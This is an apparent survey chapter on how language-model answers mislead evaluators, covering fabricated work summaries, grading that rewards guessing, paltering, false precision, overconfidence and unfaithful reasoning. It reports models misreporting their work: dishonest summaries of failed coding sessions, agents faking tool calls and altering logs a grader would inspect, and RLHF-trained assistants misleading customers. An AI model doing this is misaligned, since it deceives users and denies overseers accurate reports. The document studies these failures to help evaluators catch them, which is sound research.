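Developers now also measure how often models falsely claim to have done work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which models summarise a coding session that ended with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied's (2026) account of the results, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's rate is far lower than its 73.6% in the table above. The most likely explanation is that the failures in Anthropic's test appear in the session record, whereas a file that the model never opened leaves no trace, so the model would have to notice that something is missing.

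When a model invents an action in a research task, it can also report an invented finding based on that action. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also cautions that such figures come almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single LLM judge, and that nobody seems to have checked the verdicts claim by claim against blind human judgments.

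### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. They prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this.

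Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even 1%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth gives some credit for uncertainty, but its scoring guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Four of the ten use a language model as a grader, so a convincing wrong answer may earn the point.

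Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should say that it does not know.

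Multiple-choice grading explains a model's guess better than the details invented to support it, because the grader looks only at the chosen option and an invented quotation earns no marks. Invented details help when the evaluator reads the supporting argument, as a human rater or a reward model does. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training shifts a model towards detailed fabrications if the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that something similar happens with agents, since a rater who cannot see the log may prefer a report of complete work to an honest account of partial work.

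Agent scoring has the same flaw. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes that standard tests of tool use check only whether the final answer is correct, so a model that invents a tool's output scores the same as one that reports the failure. After o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, three later OpenAI models still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tasks that were merely long.

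Models differ in how readily they admit ignorance, so the incentive is only part of the explanation. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 answered more than 80% of a set of factual questions correctly and never declined to answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 15% of the time when it reasoned first. Gemini 2.5 Pro also pretended to have searched the web in about 40% of one part of the evaluation.

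### Why details persuade, and how to expose them

Readers probably take a name, a date or a page number as a sign of honesty, because it looks checkable and a person who invents a source risks embarrassment when someone looks it up. A model runs no comparable risk in a single answer, and the evaluator rarely checks. A detail the model writes in a moment takes minutes to verify, so a rater with three minutes can check one or two at most. Arguments dense with factual claims also tend to be more persuasive.

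False details are harder to spot among true ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results and, in the same tone, three invented claims about how the study worked, including what one of its programs did. The author noticed inconsistencies and checked the original documents, after which the model admitted inventing the claims. The documents are much better evidence that the claims were false than the admission is, because a model may also retract a true claim under pressure.

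An evaluator can quickly spot an invented quotation by checking it against a reference text, but a genuine quotation may still be irrelevant. A working link shows only that the page exists, so someone still has to read the page.

The best evidence of whether a model invented an action is a log of what it did that the model cannot alter. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents that expected a grader to inspect their records experimented with altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. Even an accurate log shows only which text reached the model. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

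When there is no text or log to check a detail against, asking the question again can show whether the model invented it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Any one of these answers alone would have looked like something the model knew. The question should be asked in a new conversation, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so that the earlier answer doesn't influence the new one.

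Repeated sampling is less reliable at detecting invented details that build on earlier ones. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, which samples several versions of a claim and measures how much their meanings differ. Inventions that directly followed another were nearly four times as common as the first in a run, but the method's warning signal was about 30% weaker for them. Once the first false detail is in the text, the model's later claims can agree with one another and still be wrong.

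## True statements chosen to mislead

A model can also defend a wrong answer by *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. One way to palter is *cherry-picking*, or presenting only the evidence that favours an answer. Other ways include answering a slightly different question and describing real events in a misleading order.

Research on human negotiators shows that true statements can mislead effectively. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, from making false statements and from staying silent about something relevant. In its example, a company's sales have grown for ten years but will be flat next year. A negotiator who mentions only the ten years of growth lets the other side expect that growth to continue.

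In one of their experiments, pairs of people negotiated over a piece of land. The buyer planned to develop it commercially, which made it worth far more than the seller realised. Some buyers were told to answer questions about their plans with something true but evasive, such as that they had only ever built homes. Of the sellers who dealt with them, 83% wrongly believed the land was for housing, compared with 38% of sellers whose buyers were told to be honest. The second figure would probably have been lower if 20% of the buyers told to be honest hadn't misled sellers with true statements anyway.

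Rogers and colleagues count something as paltering only if the speaker means to mislead. Here the word, like "tactic", describes only the text.

### A fund that nearly doubled

Suppose someone asks a model whether a fund is a safe place for their savings. In the past five years, the fund's annual returns were -60%, 18%, 22%, 15% and 20%. The model answers that the fund is safe. It adds that the fund has made money four years in a row, and that $1,000 invested four years ago would now be worth almost $2,000.

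An evaluator who checks both statements against the fund's records will find them true, since the exact figure is $1,987. But the model is cherry-picking by starting the count after the crash, because $1,000 invested a year earlier would now be worth only $795. The model also palters by talking about returns when the user asked about safety. The answer gives the evaluator no sign that there was a fifth year to check.

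Models often mention risk in a way that does little to inform the user. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play an adviser pitching a fund that its instructions described as high-risk, with opaque strategies. When the user remarked that the risks presumably weren't a concern, the model replied that every investment carries some risk and presented the opacity as a source of flexibility. The remark about risk is true of any investment, so the user learns nothing about this fund from it, yet an evaluator looking for a risk warning would find one.

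### Why checking every sentence is not enough

True statements can also mislead automated fact-checkers. A widely used method, FActScore, splits a text into small claims and checks each one separately. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built passages to defeat such methods. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events and had a model write them up as a continuous story. In their example, a man is violent before his girlfriend leaves him and goes out with someone else. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

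They then measured how often an evaluator scored an accurate summary above a misleading one, where guessing gives 50%. The rate was 50.5% for FActScore and only 64.2% for the best evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text at once. The shuffled stories contain a falsehood because the order of a story is a claim. A checker that examines each piece separately misses it because no single piece contains it.

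Models also produce such passages without being asked. Chiang and Lee (2024) found in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that Llama chat models combined verifiable facts about different people or things that share a name into one false paragraph. FActScore overrated these paragraphs too.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that mostly true claims can persuade people of something false. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model was free to lie, and by 4.55 points when it had to use only accurate claims.

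Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In these, it often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% of the original. An automated check still rated 5.9% of its claims as false, but these probably don't explain the result, since belief rose by 5.12 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with true statements paltering, and they distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. The model was told what to defend, so the results show that a model can palter successfully but not how often it does so unprompted.

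### Four forms of "machine bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech that aims to influence people without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth to avoid it. Liang and colleagues apply the idea to language models and look for four forms of it.

| Form | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Sounds persuasive but has no substance | A red car combines style, charm and adventure |
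| Paltering | Uses true statements to give a false impression | A fund has had strong returns (its high risk goes unmentioned) |
| Weasel words | Avoids commitment through vague qualifiers | Studies suggest a product may help in some cases |
| Unverified claims | Asserts something confidently without evidence | A drone system significantly cuts delivery times |

Only paltering depends on true statements. Unverified claims overlap with fabricated specifics, and a single reply often contains several forms. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples of paltering, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter that helps people with allergies. Before training, the model correctly names the two cleaners that have one and says the cheaper costs $302. After training, it recommends a $268 cleaner as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praises it for being corded and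 bagless, and says it is popular with customers, but doesn't mention that its filter type is unspecified. The omission is paltering, "may" is a weasel word, and the remark about popularity is an unverified claim.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues also measure indifference to truth with a number, the Bullshit Index. It compares a model's belief that a statement is true, *p*, which lies between 0 and 1, with its explicit claim, *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

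BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements that the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. Because *r* is a correlation, it ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model has beliefs about four features of a television, and consider three ways it might describe them to a customer.

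| Feature | Belief that it is present | Honest claims | Careless claims | Lying claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K resolution | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| HDR | 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Wi-Fi | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3D | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation *r* | | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

For the honest claims, μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and *q* is 0.5, so *r* is 0.7/0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99. For the careless claims, average belief is the same on both sides, so the correlation is zero. Consistent lying scores as low as honesty because lies also follow the model's beliefs, so Liang and colleagues also look at the sign of *r*.

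The index gives no result for a salesperson who says that every product has every feature, because there are no "false" claims to average, even though this is a clear case of indifference to truth. It also cannot detect paltering, because a model that palters may state only what it believes and therefore have an index as low as an honest model's.

### The Marketplace experiment

In the Marketplace experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant. The customer sees three products and their prices, while the assistant also has a table of the products' features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted in one version and lacked it in another, and in the third the table did not specify. A second language model then read the assistant's reply and recorded whether the assistant claimed that the feature was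 present.

The assistants were two small open models, tested before and after RLHF. An earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), had trained them on customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, before the customers learned whether the product was suitable. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer.

| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was present | Llama-2-7b claimed the feature was present |
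|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

After training, both models usually told customers that a product had the feature even when their own table showed that it did not. They still made the claim more often when it was true, so they had not become completely indifferent to the truth. A measure of how closely the claims followed the table, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

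These claims are false or unsupported, so they are not evidence of paltering. The evidence for paltering comes from a separate test in which another model, o3-mini, labelled the replies for the four forms. Paltering rose by 57.8% (apparently percentage points), unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. More than 80% of replies now earned the top satisfaction score. On two other sets of questions, each form rose by only 4 to 10%, so most of the increase was limited to questions close to the training task.

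### Which form harms decisions most

Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each form hurt the customer. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. They used a linear regression to estimate how the score changed when a reply contained one form, holding the other three constant.

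| Form | Change in score, before RLHF | Change in score, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |

Paltering's effect nearly doubled after training, making it the most harmful form. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training, and weasel words had one only before. This fits the idea that a selective truth is more dangerous than a vague or flowery statement because the customer acts on it.

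However, the regression does not show that paltering alone caused the bad purchases. The judge had to decide whether a reply misled the customer by leaving out key context, and a reply that leads to an unsuitable purchase is more likely to look misleading. The paltering label may therefore partly measure the harm it is supposed to explain. The label is also unreliable, since human annotators barely agreed on which replies contained paltering.

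### Reasoning first does not prevent it

Liang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before answering, increased both paltering (misleading with true statements) and empty rhetoric. They tested it on BullshitEval, their set of 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 kinds of assistant. The increases were largest in GPT-4o-mini, at 20.9% for empty rhetoric and 11.5% for paltering. Most models used fewer weasel words, and the effect on unverified claims varied.

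They did not establish why, but many of the scenarios cast the model as a seller, so extra reasoning may go into improving the pitch. In support of this explanation, all four forms became more common when the instructions made the model serve both the user and a company with its own interests. These replies fall somewhere between assigned and spontaneous defences, because nobody told the models to mislead but the role gave them a reason to. Most of the models tested were not built to reason before answering, so newer ones that do this by default may behave differently.

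### Did the models stop caring about the truth?

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF left the models' knowledge largely intact but made them less committed to reporting it. The claim about reporting is well supported by a result that doesn't depend on any measure of belief. When the feature was absent, the model's input contained the correct answer, but the model still gave the customer the opposite answer about 70% of the time.

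The evidence about belief is weaker. Liang and colleagues asked the model whether the product had the feature and took the probability of the first token of its answer as its belief. The model could answer only yes or no, even when the table did not specify the feature, although the question about the claim also allowed "uncertain". A model that was only guessing about an unspecified feature could therefore seem to hold a belief about it, and this affects a third of the scenarios in the main test. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

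The index looks even less reliable on BullshitEval. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952, close to the maximum, but only in scenarios where its instructions stated a product's flaws. It probably believed nearly all of those statements, so its beliefs varied too little for its claims to correlate much with them. The reported correlation of −0.48 also doesn't match the index, and should probably be −0.048.

The training conditions limit what the results show about RLHF in general. The models were small, and the customer was another language model that gave its ratings before it could find out whether it had bought the right thing. Like the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task, it lacked the evidence to catch a false claim. But the set-up is plausible, because companies often ask for a rating at the end of a chat.

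In the *RLHS* study, Liang and colleagues changed only the timing of the rating, simulating the purchase and showing the evaluator the outcome first. In a test with 200 people, customers of the two resulting models were about equally satisfied at first (3.74 out of 5 with the ordinary training and 3.69 with the new one). Once they learned what they had bought, their ratings were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. This is good evidence that the timing of the rating caused much of the harm.

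### What exposes selection

The most useful safeguard is access to the whole source, because it lets the evaluator see what the model left out. In the fund example, an evaluator with the five-year record can spot the problem in seconds, but without it even a good evaluator has little evidence to judge by. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often infer from a misleading claim and its context how readers would interpret it, but struggled to identify how it misled them when that depended on omitted information.

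An LLM judge may miss an omission even when it has the full source. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. Models were much better at spotting inserted lines. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because attention works on tokens that are present, and a gap has none. Scores rose by 35.7% when they marked each gap with a placeholder.

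A misleading argument does not indicate what it leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes, giving them the full transcript of each consultation. Judges scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79 to 94% of the time, but they scored a note with a missing fact below the correct version only 50 to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Different wording and repeated votes did not produce a usable detector of missing facts.

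It helped to have the judge first list the facts established in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Even so, the best version caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. Doctors in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people with the right expertise may be better at noticing them. Evaluators of arguments could likewise write down what a good answer would have to mention, such as a fund's worst year, before reading the model's answer.

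Evaluators can also ask for the strongest evidence against the answer, preferably in a new conversation. An experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) suggests why a new conversation helps. Xu gave LLM judges both supporting and opposing evidence for 150 claims that a benchmark labels as conflicting. Xu told the judges to use a "conflicting" verdict in such cases, yet four judges still chose one side for 21.3 to 48.0% of the claims. When Xu asked again in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. No one has independently checked the benchmark's labels, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. An opponent with access to the source can also supply the missing evidence, as in debates where a tool verifies each quotation.

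A direct question is often the easiest test. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the drive to buyers who did not ask about faults, but most disclosed it when asked directly, though some lied. The customer shopping for a vacuum cleaner could ask whether the specification for the $268 model lists a HEPA filter. The assistant must then either admit that it does not or make a false statement, which anyone with the specification can check.

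## Numbers more exact than the evidence

True figures can also mislead through *false precision*, which means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence allows. Suppose a model defends a treatment by writing that it works 67.5% of the time, based on a study in which it worked for 27 of 40 patients. The study is real and the division is correct, so an evaluator who checks both will find nothing wrong. But 40 patients are far too few to estimate the success rate to a tenth of a percentage point.

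Statisticians often express this kind of uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.675), *n* is the number of patients (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.723 ± 0.153)/1.096, or about 52% to 80%. The study is therefore consistent with a treatment that works about half the time and with one that works four times in five. One more success would have raised the observed rate to 70%. Reporting "67.5%" implies an interval roughly a tenth of a percentage point wide, which would take about 3.4 million patients. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so the real uncertainty is larger if the 40 patients were unusual.

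A figure can be both invented and falsely precise, like the Australian estimate of $25.8 million a year that a model apparently made up to defend its answer about open access journals. An evaluator can expose an invented figure by looking for its source, and a miscalculated one by repeating the calculation. To expose false precision, they have to ask how many cases or what kind of measurement the figure is based on.

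### Why exact figures seem credible

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, explain the appeal of exact figures using the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners normally assume a speaker is cooperating with them. A cooperative speaker says only what they know and gives no more detail than is useful, so a listener who hears "52 weeks" instead of "1 year" infers that the speaker knows the duration quite precisely.

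To test this, they told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely finishing dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". The choice of unit also affected decisions. Another 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike and could pay more for one with a longer battery life. The cheaper device lasted "up to 2 hours", and 26% chose it when battery life was given in hours, compared with 57% when it was given in minutes.

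In a third experiment, the larger number led to a smaller estimate, which counts against the explanation that the GPS result arose only because 120 looks like more than 2. People who read that a car company's chief research officer expected a launch in "104 weeks" predicted that any delay would last 9.6 months, compared with 17.6 months for "2 years". When the article relied on a rumour from a fan website, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Exact units made no difference when a company had a record of falsifying its accounts. The groups were small, with about 32 people each in the car experiment, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

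Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) tested more directly how people respond to exact numbers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* and InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In the first experiment, 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and rated people who gave exact answers, such as "2,611 miles", as more confident than people who gave round ones, such as "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 people played a price-guessing game and chose audience members to advise them in later rounds. They preferred advisers who had suggested amounts like $63 to those who had suggested amounts like $60.

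Exact figures from people are usually reasonable to trust. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that the more precise people's estimates were, the more accurate and confident they tended to be, and that precision gave information beyond people's stated confidence. Someone who says 2,611 miles has probably looked it up. A language model can write an exact figure as easily as a round one, without having looked anything up.

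People who want to persuade often avoid numbers. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments in which incentives to persuade made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to describe an estimate in words. They also slanted their words more than their numbers. Vague wording is thus an alternative to false precision, and it is harder to prove wrong.

### Does it work when a machine gives the figure?

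No published experiment appears to have given evaluators the same model answer with exact figures in one version and rounded figures in another. The closest evidence is in *The power of precise numbers* (2013), in which Zhang and Schwarz tested a much simpler program. They asked 112 people to estimate what a retailer had paid for a DVD drive that sold for either $29.75 or $30. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed a cost $4.70 below the exact price but $8.20 below the round one, so the exact price influenced their guesses more. When a computer program had supposedly calculated the price as the average of three shops' prices, the guesses were $8.10 below the exact price and $7.60 below the round one, not a significant difference.

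Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people give weight to exactness only when they think someone chose it to communicate something. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot, which is a program but writes like a knowledgeable person. The program in their experiment also reported an average, and averages usually aren't round numbers, so people could infer little from the cents.

Researchers could directly test whether false precision helps a model's wrong answers pass. They could write the supporting figure in each of a set of wrong answers as "67.5%", "about two thirds" or "27 of 40", then compare how often human evaluators and LLM judges accept each version. Until someone does this, the claim is a plausible inference from research on human speakers.

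### Doubting the number and accepting the story

Models use unsupported figures when their instructions allow deception. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, analysed 3,360 arguments on social issues that four families of models wrote under such instructions. One cites "a recent WHO report" for the claims that 15% of imported medicines are counterfeit or substandard and that reports of adverse events are 78% higher for imported drugs. Another claims that cultured meat reduces greenhouse gas emissions by 82 to 87%, without mentioning that current technology cannot achieve this. Giving a range makes the claim look careful, but the omission matters far more than the width of the range. Because the arguments were assigned, they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

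After an experiment with 602 people, Yeo and colleagues interviewed ten participants, who thought aloud while reading arguments of this kind. Several spotted dubious figures. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but thought the situation was possible if the numbers were ignored. Another doubted the figures in an argument about investment but said its claim that investing abroad slows development at home "seems really true".

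The clearest case involved a participant who opposed a ban on selling petrol cars. An argument for the ban included an invented research finding that switching to electric vehicles would cut toxic emissions by over 90%. The participant did not know whether the numbers were real, but said "I guess it could be like that" and moved from strong opposition (6 on a seven-point scale) to neutral (4).

Doubting the figure therefore did not protect the participants enough. They set it aside and asked whether the rest of the story was possible, when it would have been better to ask what evidence remained. An evaluator who disregards the 90% figure for the ban on petrol cars would need another reason to believe that the cut in emissions is large.

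The interviews don't show whether the figures helped persuade anyone, because no one read the same story without them. Exactness may not have mattered, since "over 90%" is a round figure. Interviews with ten participants can show that people sometimes react this way, but not how often.

### When a model says it is 98% sure

Models can also give a percentage for their confidence in an answer. These percentages are *calibrated* if the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, researchers have to check calibration by comparing the percentages with results over many questions.

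Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a preregistered plan. They designed one set, LifeEval, so that its questions vary only in difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability.

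*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports how confident newer models said they were on 41 questions about financial documents, each asked three times. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) instead studied predictions of success. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13 because they were already solved or badly stated.

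| Source | Model and task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, all question sets | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, age at death within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, age at death within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| *Clean Scores* | GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 102 of 123 (83%) |
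| *Clean Scores* | Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 92% | 110 of 123 (89%) |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 61.7% | 9 of 87 (10%) |

The models were overconfident on average, but the error varied with difficulty in the LifeEval results. Their confidence fell too little as the task got harder, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. People make the same error. This error is especially unhelpful to evaluators, who most need a reliable warning on hard questions.

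GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, including the 21 that the grader marked wrong, so its percentages could not help anyone find the errors. Its actual accuracy was probably somewhat higher than the table shows, since the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording. Fable 5's percentages were much closer to its accuracy.

The conjectures give the most extreme result, but the method exaggerates it. The model picked only problems it expected to solve, so the list would include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. The percentages were still of some use for ranking the problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. These counts are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

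Some models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically impossible to answer without special knowledge. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than the guessing strategy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

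ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That compares Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores are identical to three decimal places. On 200 questions, such a ranking is itself more exact than the evidence.

An unrounded percentage also doesn't show that a model has assessed its chances carefully, so an evaluator has little reason to trust "73%" more than "75%". On LifeEval, the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models, which were better calibrated on average. But the pattern doesn't hold across individual models. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of the time, and its confidence was off by an average of 6 points when Michael and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded less than half the time and was off by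 10 points.

### Asking what the figure rests on

An evaluator can ask the model for the count behind a percentage and check it against the source. A count such as "27 of 40" shows how much one case matters and lets the evaluator calculate a confidence interval. For forecasts and estimates, the evaluator can ask whether anyone could have calculated the figure. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a "congruence principle" from earlier research, under which the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome. A stated confidence of 95% means little unless someone has measured how often the model's answers to similar questions are correct when it gives that figure.

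Research on human communication suggests that raters will not mark a model down much for giving ranges. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but did not dislike advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. The five studies in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* found that stating the uncertainty around a figure lowered trust only slightly. A model should therefore lose little credibility by writing that a treatment worked for 27 of 40 patients, so the true rate is probably between 52% and 80%.

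## Reasoning that looks valid and is not

An answer can rest on true statements and sensibly rounded figures and still be wrong because a step between them doesn't follow. Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. An argument for a wrong answer must therefore contain a false premise, a step that doesn't follow, or both. An evaluator can look up a premise but has to redo the reasoning to find a bad step, because a tidy series of steps looks much the same even when one of them doesn't follow.

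### How a wrong answer gets its steps

A model may settle on a conclusion and then write reasons that fit it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern, and correctly answered "no". When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. Someone who saw only the second answer would find a coherent argument with accurate geography.

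Sometimes only one step in an argument is false. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions to school maths problems. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. Dividing 1,150 by 400 gives 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The model gave the quotient as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons, and correctly calculated the cost as $200, or $100 each, so a reader who checks only the last few lines will find no error.

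An argument can also infer that one thing caused another just because it came first. Suppose someone asks whether speed cameras made a road safer, and a model answers yes because crashes fell from twelve in the year before the council installed them to seven in the year after. Both counts may be accurate, but councils often install cameras after an unusually bad year, and crashes would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing the road with similar roads that got no cameras would help expose the error. Some of the arguments that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators contained subtler causal fallacies.

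A missing case is harder to see because every statement before the conclusion is true. Suppose a model argues that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, and shows that *n* = 1, 2 and 3 give 43, 47 and 53. The formula keeps producing primes up to *n* = 39, so an evaluator could check dozens more values and become more confident each time. At *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. It is more useful for the evaluator to ask why the pattern should continue, since the examples give no reason that it would.

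### When the answer comes before the reasons

A model's chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached the answer. An evaluator who checks an unfaithful chain of thought is checking reasoning that did not produce the answer.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts early evidence from Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that planted hints suggesting a particular answer shifted models' answers, while the models' reasoning never mentioned the hints. Later researchers found that some reasoning models explicitly denied seeing a hint they had used. Researchers dispute how much omitting a hint proves, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it.

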